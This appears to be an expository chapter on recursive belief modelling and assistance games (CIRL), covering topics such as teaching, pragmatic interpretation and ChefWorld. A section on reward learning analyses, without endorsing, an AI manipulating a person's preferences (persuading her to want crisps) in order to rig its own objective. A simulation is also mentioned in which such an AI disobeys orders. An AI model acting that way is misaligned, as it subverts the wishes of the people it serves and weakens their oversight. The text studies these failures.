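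Suppose a level-2 AI gives each door a 50% chance of hiding the tiger. It knows that the person, at level 1, does too, and that she knows the AI's probabilities. The AI first predicts that she will listen, because opening a door would give her an average reward of −45. It then works out what she would believe afterwards. If she hears a growl on the left, she will be 85% sure that the tiger is there. She will also think there is a 74.5% chance (0.85² + 0.15²) that the AI heard a growl on the left too and leans the same way. If she hears a growl on the right, her beliefs will be the mirror image.

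Finally, the AI uses its own observation, a growl on the left and no creak.

| Tiger | Growl the person heard | AI's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 72.25% |
| Left | Right | 12.75% |
| Right | Left | 2.25% |
| Right | Right | 12.75% |

The AI is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left and 74.5% sure that the person leans left too. If she does, she is 74.5% sure that the AI leans left, and if she leans right, she gives that a 25.5% chance. On average, the AI expects her to give a 62% chance that it leans left, so its confidence falls with every layer.

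The layers of belief matter because opening a door resets the game. On the last turn, opening a door is worth the risk only if the person is at least 90% sure. One growl is not enough, but a second from the same side would make her 97% sure. On earlier turns, she also has to consider whether the AI will open a door first and make her information useless.

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's level-1 calculations, modelling the other player made no difference in a one-turn game but raised the expected reward in two- and three-turn games. A player who treated the other as noise assumed that the other had a 10% chance of opening the left door each turn and a 10% chance of opening the right. After one growl in the three-turn game, a player using the nested model could put these chances at about 1% and 2.5%.

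Without a level 0, the first step of the update never finishes, because solving the person's problem requires solving the AI's, which requires solving hers. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore describe exact solutions of the infinitely nested version as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can calculate approximations to greater and greater depth, but no finite calculation gives the exact answer. They also describe self-reference as an obstacle, because a perfectly optimal AI would have to model a person who is modelling that same AI. They compare this obstacle to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. Going deeper may not bring the AI's choice closer to the one it would make at the limit. In the email game, for example, every finite number of confirmations leads to A, but common knowledge would allow B.

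Finite versions also take a lot of computation, because of dimension, history and nesting. The dimension is high because the AI needs a probability for every combination of a physical state and a model of the person. Even with two doors there are infinitely many combinations, since her probability for the left door can be any number from 0 to 1. History adds work because a plan must cover every possible observation sequence. The tiger game has six combinations of growl and creak, so a three-turn plan must choose among three actions in 43 situations (1 + 6 + 36), which allows about 3 × 10^20 plans. Nesting multiplies the work again, because if the AI considers M models at each level, a level-l problem requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about 1,000.

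### Ways to stop the chain

The simplest solution is to fix each player's level of reasoning. In level-k reasoning, a level-k player responds best to a level k−1 partner, and the modeller must specify what level 0 does. Suppose that in the original email game, level-0 players choose B as soon as they know about the change. A level-1 person then waits until she receives a confirmation. A level-1 AI chooses B after the first message, but a level-2 AI expects the person to wait for her confirmation, so it waits for one more message. Each player requires one more message for every two further levels. Two level-1 players act together on 98% of changed days, while players who reason without limit never do.

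*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) simulated two artificial agents that had to swap corners on a 3 × 3 grid. When neither modelled the other's beliefs, both took the shortest route and got stuck in the central square. When one did, it predicted the other's move and went around. The simulation never gave both agents this model. If it had, each would have expected the other to take the centre and both would have made the detour, so a fixed level of nesting works well only when the partner's level is the one the player assumes.

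The cognitive hierarchy, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, relaxes this assumption. A level-k player expects a mixture of all lower levels, and gives level h the probability

g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], where f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h!

for every h below k. The function f is the Poisson distribution, and τ is the average level in the population. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of partners to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the email game, a level-2 AI that has sent one confirmation would then give about 70% to the person choosing B. This is just over two-thirds, so the AI chooses B, whereas a level-2 AI that expects only level-1 partners would wait. Experiments on how deeply people reason can supply an estimate of τ.

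Another option is to continue until further reasoning changes nothing. At that fixed point, each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In the bridge example, if level 0 picks at random, level 1 starts an arch because the 50% chance that its partner does so exceeds the required 2/7, and every higher level does the same. If level 0 starts an arch only 20% of the time, all higher levels build beams. Some models of teaching look for a fixed point between how the person demonstrates a goal and how the AI interprets her demonstration. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object to equilibrium as a general guide because a game may have several equilibria, and because an equilibrium policy doesn't specify what to do when the partner isn't following the equilibrium.

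Chance can also end the chain. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two AIs that watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated AIs watch a further simulation, and so on, but each simulation has a small chance, say 1%, of failing to start. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly without a fixed end, which can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. The method requires an exact simulation of both players, so it does not extend to a human partner.

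For an AI that works with people, a distribution over levels is the most defensible of these choices. The AI does not have to commit to one guess about how many levels deep the person reasons, and it can revise the distribution as she acts. But revision can only help if at least one of the models the AI considers fits her.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Suppose an AI builds many bridges with the same person. It assigns 50% probability to "she always starts an arch" and 50% to "she always starts a beam", but she actually copies the AI's previous choice. After she has started one of each, both models are ruled out, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

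In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that two players who avoid this failure eventually predict each other accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The players repeat a game indefinitely. Each has a prior over the other's policies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses a best response. The result holds if each prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the policy the other player actually follows.

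Priors that meet this condition for both players are hard to find, because each player's actual policy depends on that player's prior. Suppose the AI considers every policy that uses only the last ten moves. Its best response to a mixture of these may depend on the entire history, so its own policy can fall outside the set. If the person uses the same set, each player may give the other's actual policy a probability of zero. Including every policy a computer could carry out doesn't solve the problem, because a computer generally can't calculate the exact best response to a mixture of them all.

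Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if that program also consults the oracle. Ordinarily this would lead to a contradiction, because a program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 50%, then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, so neither answer is wrong.

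The set of policies that programs can compute with such an oracle contains its own best responses. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that for a broad class of priors over this set, the Bayes-optimal policy is also in the set. A Bayesian player can therefore assign positive probability to other Bayesian players as powerful as itself.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) returned to the problem with a class of policies that works for any computable game. These policies are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can generally tell when it has. In known repeated games, Bayesian players in this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. When the players don't know the game, the convergence result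 covers those who use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

These results show that two players can hold consistent beliefs about each other, but they do not provide a prior that an engineer could give the AI. A person is also unlikely to follow a Bayes-optimal policy. The AI's half of the condition is easier to meet, because the AI only has to include models of what people actually do, such as going to the canteen at 8:40. Even if both halves hold, the players may converge to a poor equilibrium. For example, if a person and an AI each start out expecting the other to build beams, both will build beams and find that their predictions were correct.

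## The assistance game: only the human knows the goal

In the example of the glimpsed plan, the chain of beliefs grew because each player might have seen something without the other knowing. In the assistance game, the only secret between the players is what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the first version in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell calls it the simplest case of a wider class of assistance games.

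### The elements of the game and one round of play

The table below lists the elements of the game, with h for the human's action and a for the AI's.

| Element | What it is | In the Minecraft game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of world states s | Every arrangement of blocks and players |
| A_H and A_A | The actions open to the human and to the AI | Moving, placing a block, breaking a block |
| T | The probability of each next state, given s, h and a | The rules of the game |
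| Θ | The set of possible goals θ | Every possible house plan |
| R(s, h, a; θ) | The reward that both players receive | 1 for a correct move, −1 for a wrong one |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and goal, which both players know | How likely each plan is |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much an early finish matters |

Before the first round, a starting state and a goal are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees the goal, which stays the same until the game ends. In each round, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. They then receive the reward and see each other's actions, and T determines the next state. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a common variant in which the human moves first and the AI can respond within the same round.

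The reward counts towards the AI's objective, but the AI doesn't see it, because its value could reveal the goal. The AI's policy can depend on past states and actions, while the human's can also depend on θ. The optimal joint policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward t rounds away is multiplied by γ^t.

The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning, but the human still has a reason to teach and the AI to learn, because an AI that knows her goal can get more reward for both of them. The AI has no reason to learn what it cannot use. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of an AI that can only design computer chips. It should learn only what the human wants from a chip.

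### Two older models of the person

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. It usually assumes a solitary human, who acts as well as she can (or nearly so) for her own immediate purposes, as if no AI were watching. But people often act differently when they teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would also show where the spare coffee is, and an AI that assumed a solitary human might infer that she opened the cupboard for its own sake.

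The assumption can also stop the AI from learning what the human wants, even if she makes no mistakes. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a person and an AI have stacked two blocks and have two still to place. The goal is either a low shape, which requires the next block to go at the side, or a tall one, which allows it to go at the side or on top. The person wants the low shape, but the AI gives that only a 25% chance. She puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational human working alone would always do this for the low shape and half the time for the tall one, so Bayes' rule raises the AI's estimate for the low shape to 40%. The AI still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts the last block on top. She had no better move, since putting her block on top would also have led to the tall shape. With these two goals, the same thing happens whenever the AI starts with less than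 a one-third probability on the low shape.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats the person as part of the environment. In its hidden-goal Markov decision process, the person has a goal, such as finding a particular folder on a computer, and the AI sees her actions but not the goal. The model includes a fixed policy for her, which gives the probability of each action for every state and goal. The AI therefore faces an ordinary POMDP in which only the goal is hidden.

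This approach does not require the person's policy to be good, and the AI can learn the policy by watching her. The resulting AI substantially reduced the work human subjects had to do in two computer games. In the basic model, the person cannot react to what the AI believes, although Fern and colleagues note that their framework can accommodate richer models of her.

In the assistance game, the human is a player who chooses her policy with the AI's reactions in mind. This assumption is more realistic for someone who knows the AI well than for someone who has never thought about how it learns. For people who don't adapt to the AI, a policy estimated from their behaviour is probably the better model.

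### One coordinator in place of two players

An assistance game has two decision-makers, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that replacing them with one imaginary coordinator turns the game into a POMDP. The coordinator sees every state and action but not the goal. In each round, it gives the AI an action and gives the human a decision rule, which lists one action for each possible goal. The human then takes the action listed for her own goal.

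Suppose the list is "break a block if the plan has three layers, otherwise wait". If she breaks a block, the coordinator knows the plan has three layers. When a list allows the same action for several goals, the coordinator uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

The coordinator is a single agent who cannot see the full state, so its problem is a POMDP. The hidden state combines a world state and a goal, so there are |S| × |Θ| possible hidden states. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same expected reward. The players can also carry out any plan the coordinator makes, because both see everything the coordinator sees and can work out the instructions themselves.

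An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, not the history that produced it. The game therefore has an optimal joint policy in which the AI's action depends only on the state and its belief about the goal, and the human's action depends only on these and the goal itself. The state and belief together are a sufficient statistic for the history. If the AI also had private information, the coordinator would generally have to track everything each player might have seen. The reduced problem can still be very hard to solve, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of goals.

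This is also how the assistance game avoids the endless chain. The human knows the prior, has seen every action and knows the decision rule she followed, so she can calculate exactly what the AI believes about her goal, and the AI knows she can. The only uncertainty left is the AI's uncertainty about the goal.

The calculation is correct only if both players assume the same decision rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the optimal joint policy as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees the goal. If the human might be following a different rule from the one the AI assumes, each player must again reason about how the other is reasoning.

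In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) uses an example about lava to show what can go wrong. A person demonstrates a route on a practice map, and the AI must then choose between a map with lava and one without. She either likes or dislikes lava, but her preference doesn't affect which practice routes are best, and at least two are equally good. The players could agree that one route means "I like lava" and the other means "I don't", and the AI would then always choose correctly. As with the red and blue buttons, the opposite code would work just as well, and there is also an equilibrium in which the AI learns nothing from her choice. But if she uses one code and the AI uses the other, the AI always chooses wrongly.

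Filan raises a more extreme case, in which the human has a keyboard. One equilibrium is for her to type out her whole reward function and leave the rest to the AI. Hadfield-Menell replies that such codes can carry an enormous amount of information but are very brittle, because a small mismatch could make the AI do the opposite of what she wants. An AI that learns by watching her do things for their own sake gets less information, but her mistakes are less likely to be disastrous. The reduction to a POMDP ignores this trade-off because misunderstandings can't arise under a coordinator.

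### Paperclips and staples

A two-step game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why the human's best policy isn't always to act as if she were alone. She makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The AI sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The AI's prior over θ is uniform from 0 to 1.

A solitary human makes two of whichever item she values more. She would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, which has zero probability. If she makes two staples, the AI learns that θ is below 0.5 and on average 0.25. It needs only this average because the reward is linear in θ. It expects 90 staples to be worth 67.5 (90 × 0.75) and 50 of each item to be worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. Together, the players always make 92 of the item she prefers. Its average value to her is 0.75, so the expected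 total reward is 69.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Making two staples earns 1.02 and making one of each earns 1, so a human working alone would make two staples. If she does the same with the AI, it makes 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the AI infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own move, but the AI's move earns 4.1 more.

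In effect, she chooses between 92 staples, 92 paperclips and 51 of each. The mixture is worth 51 whatever θ is. The staples are worth 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 when θ is above 41/92, and the paperclips are worth 92θ, which is less than 51 when θ is below 51/92. Her best policy is therefore to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The AI's responses remain optimal after she changes her policy, so the two policies are best responses to each other.

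The expected total rises from 69 to about 69.3. The gain is small because she changes her action for only 11% of the possible values of θ. Within that range, she gains 5 at the midpoint and nothing at either end, for an average of 2.5.

Teaching could also add little to the expected total. An AI that ignored her action would always make 50 of each, for an expected total of 51.5. Watching a solitary human raises this to 69. The total is 69.27 when she teaches, and it would be only 69.28 if the AI could read θ directly. The example proves that a solitary human's policy can fall short of the best response to an AI that expects that policy, but it is a poor guide to how much teaching usually helps.

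### Teaching the AI where to go

The gain was much larger in a simulation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran on a grid. The reward for standing on a square depended on its distance from each of 3 or 10 landmarks. Each landmark had a weight between −1 and 1, so some were worth approaching and others avoiding. Both players knew where the landmarks were, but only the human knew the weights. In the first half of the game, a simulated human steered a path from the centre while the AI watched. The AI then started from a random square and moved on its own. It inferred the weights using a standard form of IRL that assumes the human acts alone and is noisily rational.

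The researchers compared two simulated humans. One was solitary and simply collected as much reward as possible, which in their illustration meant going straight to the best spot and staying there. The other chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each landmark, and θ is the list of weights, so the first term is the reward for the path. φ_θ is the average pattern of visits the AI would expect from a person with those weights, so the second term penalises paths that would mislead it. η sets how much being understood matters relative to the immediate reward. In the illustration, this human visited both areas of high reward, and the AI learned about both.

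They tried both humans on 500 random sets of weights. The main measure was regret, which is how much less reward the AI's policy earns than the best policy for the true weights. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages:

| | Regret after watching the solitary human | Regret after watching the teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| 3 landmarks | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 landmarks | 16.1 | 4.3 |

Teaching helped more here than in the paperclip game because a path to the best spot gives little information about the rest of the grid, and the AI could start anywhere. With ten landmarks, regret fell by almost three-quarters, but the AI's estimate of the rewards was still poor. Its distance from the true rewards fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The AI apparently learned enough to choose good destinations without learning the rewards across the whole grid.

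A second test varied how rational the AI assumed the human to be. Regret was lowest for intermediate values. An AI that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the human's path, while one that expects perfect behaviour learns less than it could, because many different weights have the same best path and the human cannot tell it which is right.

No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew the exact weights and how the AI would interpret each path, so the results show what a very good teacher could achieve. The AI still benefited from teaching even though it assumed the human was acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from that assumption.

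### When there is no fixed goal to learn

All these results assume that the human knows her goal and that it stays the same. When Filan asked whether this was realistic, Hadfield-Menell said it depends on what θ stands for. If θ is what would be best for her overall, it may well stay the same, but she cannot simply observe it. If θ is how she feels today, she may know it, but it will change.

One way to relax the assumption is to let the human discover her preferences. Hadfield-Menell describes a model by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, the assistive multi-armed bandit, in which she learns what she likes by trying different options. Someone who has never had tea or coffee may choose tea first, but it would be a mistake for the AI to serve her only tea from then on. It should wait until she has tried both, and it can help her explore. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,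 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead assumes that the human has a definite utility function but doesn't know how to find actions that would improve on the status quo. She tells the AI, with some random error, which of various actions she would choose, and it uses her answers to recommend something better. Similarly, a patient may be able to say which side effects she minds most but not to devise the treatment herself.

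The AI can also handle changing preferences, up to a point. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated assistance game in which the human's preference can change every round. The AI therefore has to learn how she expresses whatever she wants at the time, because working out a single goal once is not enough.

Even a constant goal causes problems if the AI's set of possible goals doesn't include it, which is the grain-of-truth problem again. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a social network that measures how much people use it but not how much they regret doing so. He and his collaborators simulated a repeated game in which a person gives orders and the AI decides whether to follow them. Irrelevant features did little harm because the AI eventually ruled them out, but missing features could make it confidently wrong, and sometimes it disobeyed in the first round.

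Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the deeper objection that the single function an assistance game tries to learn may not exist. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks them all, which Berlin denies is possible. The usual technical reply is to keep several objectives and rule out only options worse than another on every count. Spizzirri answers that the AI must still choose one of the remaining options. It can apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which he thinks would not scale.

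This is a serious objection to treating θ as a complete account of someone's values. It matters much less for building a wall or finding a folder, and Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tasks that people monitor. Asking the person is also more promising than he acknowledges, at least for the few decisions where important values conflict.

### When the AI can change what it is learning

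The hardest objection concerns the AI's influence on the person. In the game as defined, the AI gains nothing by manipulating her, because the reward depends on a fixed goal. But a real AI has to infer the goal from her behaviour, which it can affect. Stuart Armstrong explores the consequences in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*.

Suppose a person wants a home-cooked dinner, which the AI has a 50% chance of getting right. The AI could first talk her into wanting crisps, which it can always supply. Her policy is then "pursue dinner, unless the AI has persuaded me to pursue crisps". To treat the second half as a mistake, the AI would need to know which parts of a policy express someone's values and which are errors, and behaviour alone cannot show this. Armstrong notes that there would be no problem if the AI could already recognise every manipulative action.

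Alternatively, the AI might treat her whole policy as rational and attribute a compound goal to her, in which dinner counts if the AI leaves her alone and crisps count if it persuades her. Formally, the AI is then only learning her goal, but in practice it is choosing the goal. If dinner and crisps are each worth 10 under the compound goal, persuading her yields 10 and leaving her alone yields 5 on average, so the AI persuades her. If crisps are worth only 4, it leaves her alone. She behaves the same way in both cases, because she always pursues whatever she currently wants, so the AI's decision depends on the values it happened to start with.

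Armstrong considers scaling the two parts so that neither is easier to satisfy, which would remove the incentive to persuade her. But the AI would have to know which goals are compound, and any goal can be rewritten as a mixture of others. A commenter on the essay suggests that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation, because both players see the whole world state, which doesn't include her state of mind. A better model would add a hidden mental state that the AI's actions can alter. Another commenter asks how any AI could be expected to help someone who can't work out what she wants. That question leaves out part of the danger, because the person in this example knew what she wanted before the AI changed her wish.

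*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would rule out such behaviour. A learning process is unriggable if the AI cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. It is uninfluenceable if learning the reward function consists of learning facts about the environment. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

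The definitions don't specify which facts should count. If the relevant fact is what the person wanted before the AI did anything, the AI gains nothing by persuading her to want crisps. But it would also have to ignore a change of mind caused by good advice, such as a warning that the dinner contains something she is allergic to. To treat the two cases differently, the AI needs a standard for which influences on her wishes are legitimate, and it cannot derive that standard from her behaviour alone.

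## Teaching and interpreting at the same time

In the grid simulation, the simulated human chose her path partly to inform the AI, but the AI assumed that she was acting alone. An AI that knew she was teaching could have learned more from the same path. For instance, it could have interpreted a detour to a second-best spot as a deliberate hint that the spot was worth knowing about. If she could rely on the AI to interpret detours this way, a shorter detour might be enough. The best way for her to choose a path and the best way for the AI to interpret it therefore depend on each other.

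Researchers name the players by how far they follow this loop. Unlike a solitary human, a pedagogic human also considers what the AI will learn from each action. A literal AI interprets actions as if the human were solitary, while a pragmatic AI interprets them as if the human were pedagogic. "Pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where pragmatics is the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. The grid simulation paired a pedagogic human with a literal AI. Models in which both players follow the loop grew out of research on how people teach and talk to each other.

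### How people teach by example

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled a teacher who knows a concept and picks examples of it, and a learner who has to work out the concept from the examples:

P_teacher(example | concept) ∝ P_learner(concept | example)^α

P_learner(concept | example) ∝ P_teacher(example | concept) × P(concept).

The learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the teacher chooses examples by the same softmax formula, with α in place of β. The value of an example is the logarithm of the learner's confidence in the right concept after seeing it. A teacher with α = 0 picks true examples at random, and one with a very high α always picks the most convincing example.

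The teacher's rule for choosing examples and the learner's rule for interpreting them depend on each other, so Shafto and colleagues solve them by repetition. They start with a teacher who picks true examples at random, work out what a learner would conclude, recalculate the teacher's choices, and repeat the last two steps until the numbers reach a fixed point, where they stop changing.

Their smallest example amounts to a game with three squares in a row. The concept is a run of one or more adjacent squares, and the teacher reveals whether two of the squares are in it. Suppose the concept is the whole row. Revealing the middle square and either end would leave the learner 50% sure, because a run of just those two squares would also fit. Revealing both ends would leave no doubt. With α = 1, a teacher who starts by choosing each pair a third of the time therefore reveals the ends half the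 time after one step (1 out of 0.5 + 1 + 0.5).

The learner gains from this too. Suppose the teacher reveals that the left square is in the concept and the right square is not. The concept could be the left square alone or the left and middle squares, and with a random teacher both are equally likely. But a teacher with only the left square in mind could have revealed a pair that identified the concept. After one step, she picks this ambiguous pair only 20% of the time. A teacher with the left and middle squares in mind has no unambiguous pair and picks this one a third of the time. The learner should now be 62.5% sure that the middle square is in the concept, even though the teacher did not reveal it, and further steps push this towards certainty.

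Shafto and colleagues tested the model on people using a larger version of the game, in which the concept is a rectangle on a board. They asked 18 students to teach rectangles by placing two points on the board, and a computer marked each point as inside or outside. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge of the rectangle. Points in these positions rule out the most alternatives. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, whereas students who picked the points themselves did not.

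Another of their experiments separated the effect of the examples from the effect of what people believed about their source. Each of 84 people saw three lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Some sets of lines came from people who had tried to teach the category, and others were random. For both kinds of set, the researchers told some participants that a teacher had chosen the lines and told others that the choice was random. Participants who believed a teacher had chosen the lines inferred a narrower category.

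This is good evidence that people allow for a teacher's intentions, but weaker evidence about how they would work with an AI. The researchers told participants either to teach or that someone was teaching them, and nobody had a live partner. Someone busy making dinner may not think of herself as a teacher. Students who had already played the teacher also followed the model more closely as learners. Shafto and colleagues suggest that these students may have remembered which examples teachers use, in which case they would not have needed recursive reasoning.

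### The same loop in language

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012, applies similar reasoning to words. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its three layers. A literal listener L₀ considers only whether an utterance u is true of an object s. A speaker S₁ chooses words for their effect on L₀, and a pragmatic listener L₁ interprets the words as the choice of S₁:

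L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) if u is true of s, and 0 otherwise

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s).

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of a long sentence.

Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use one word to pick out one of them. If she says "blue", the literal listener is split evenly between the two blue objects. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. With α = 1 and no costs, she says "blue" a third of the time when she means the circle and half the time when she means the blue square. The pragmatic listener is therefore 60% sure that she means the blue square. With α = 4, this rises to 89%.

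The pragmatic listener's guess still depends on its prior. If the listener had initially considered the circle 70% likely and the square 30%, then with α = 1 the circle would remain the better guess, at 61%. An AI with a strong enough wrong belief about what a person wants can likewise interpret her hint correctly and still act on the wrong goal.

The equations allow the players to reason beyond three layers. According to *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), research on human communication has mostly covered the literal listener, the pragmatic listener, and speakers who address one or the other. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) compared deeper versions of the model with people's answers in an online game of this kind. The match improved over the first few rounds of reasoning and then got worse.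 The standard model did best with a single round beyond the literal listener.

Zaslavsky and colleagues also disproved a common belief that each further round of reasoning makes communication better. They showed that the repeated reasoning maximises the randomness of the speaker's choices plus α times the expected success of communication, so success can fall while the sum rises. In a basic case where every word fits every object at least slightly, further reasoning leads towards a speaker who picks words at random if α is below 1, and towards a perfect code if α is above 1. This result is a reason not to assume that an AI will understand people better if it reasons through more layers. The threshold doesn't carry over directly to assistance games, though, because the human there is trying to get reward rather than raise the listener's confidence.

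### Teaching as a means to an end

Fisac and colleagues brought the recursive reasoning between teacher and learner into the assistance game. In their version, the human wants the task to go well, and she teaches the AI only to the extent that a better-informed AI will help her more.

In their version, the human sees the AI's action a before she chooses her own action h. Let b be the AI's belief about her goal θ, and let Q(s, b, h, a; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect if they take these actions in state s. Four equations describe the players.

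Her choice: P(h | s, b, a; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, h, a; θ))

The AI's new belief: b′(θ) ∝ P(h | s, b, a; θ) × b(θ)

The AI's choice: the action a that maximises Σ b(θ) P(h | s, b, a; θ) Q(s, b, h, a; θ), summed over θ and h

The value of a move: Q(s, b, h, a; θ) = R(s, h, a; θ) + γ E[Q(s′, b′, h′, a′; θ)].

The last of these is a Bellman equation, which splits the value of a move into its immediate reward and the expected value of what follows. In an ordinary POMDP, the modeller supplies the probability of each observation in advance, and so can calculate the new belief without knowing the value of any move. Here the observation is the human's action, whose probability depends on Q, and Q in turn depends on b′, the belief that her action will produce. To know what breaking a block is worth, she has to know what the AI will conclude from it, which depends on how much breaking a block is worth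 to people with different plans.

In the two-button machine, the person's choices and the AI's interpretation can support each other, forming a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. Suppose the right object is worth 1, the wrong one is worth nothing, and β = 2. If the AI treats the red button as a request for the red object, a person who wants that object presses red 88% of the time. If she was equally likely to want either object, an AI that knows how she chooses will be 88% sure she wants the red one when she presses red. It will then fetch the red object, as she assumed.

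Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last round, where Q is just the immediate reward because there is no future to influence. In each earlier round, they look for a fixed point between her choice probabilities and the AI's interpretation of them, although there may be several. The method assumes that she knows what the AI believes, or can infer it from the AI's behaviour. It treats any mistakes she makes about this as part of the noise in her choices.

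### ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tried the method on ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human and the AI can both chop and slice, but only the AI can purée or toast. They earn a reward only for completing the human's recipe, which she doesn't tell the AI.

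In one case, the human wants soup, but the AI starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. The literal AI assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it treats waiting as compatible with salad, since she could be leaving the spinach to the AI. It never discovers its mistake. The pragmatic AI reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear, so it concludes that she wants soup. She acts the same way with both AIs, but only the pragmatic one completes the recipe.

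They also calculated how often each approach succeeds with four recipes that the AI initially considers equally likely.

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary human, literal AI | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic AI | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human's choices are so noisy that neither approach succeeds much more than one time in four. At β = 5, teaching and pragmatic interpretation together raise the success rate from 46% to 97%. The pragmatic pair at β = 2.5 does about as well as the literal pair with a human who never makes a mistake.

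These results were computed with a simulated human who follows exactly the rule that the AI attributes to her, which no real person would do. Both players change at once in the table, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from her teaching and how much from the AI's interpretation. Only the soup example isolates the effect of the AI's interpretation.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games with a faster method. Sometimes the human in their solutions takes an action that is worse for the task but signals her goal more clearly, and the pair gets more reward because the AI learns it sooner. In one example, she wants to make either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). She can signal her goal without sacrifice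 by starting with bread for the sandwich or tomatoes for the soup, because she needs those ingredients anyway.

### Four levels of reasoning about two blocks

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac asked when a single round of such reasoning is enough. In their block-building example, the pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong block. The table gives the pair's total for the last two blocks.

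| | Low shape, AI builds at the side | Low shape, AI builds on top | Tall shape, AI builds at the side | Tall shape, AI builds on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human builds at the side** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Human builds on top** | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose again that the human wants the low shape, which needs both blocks at the side, but the AI now assigns that goal a probability of only 20%.

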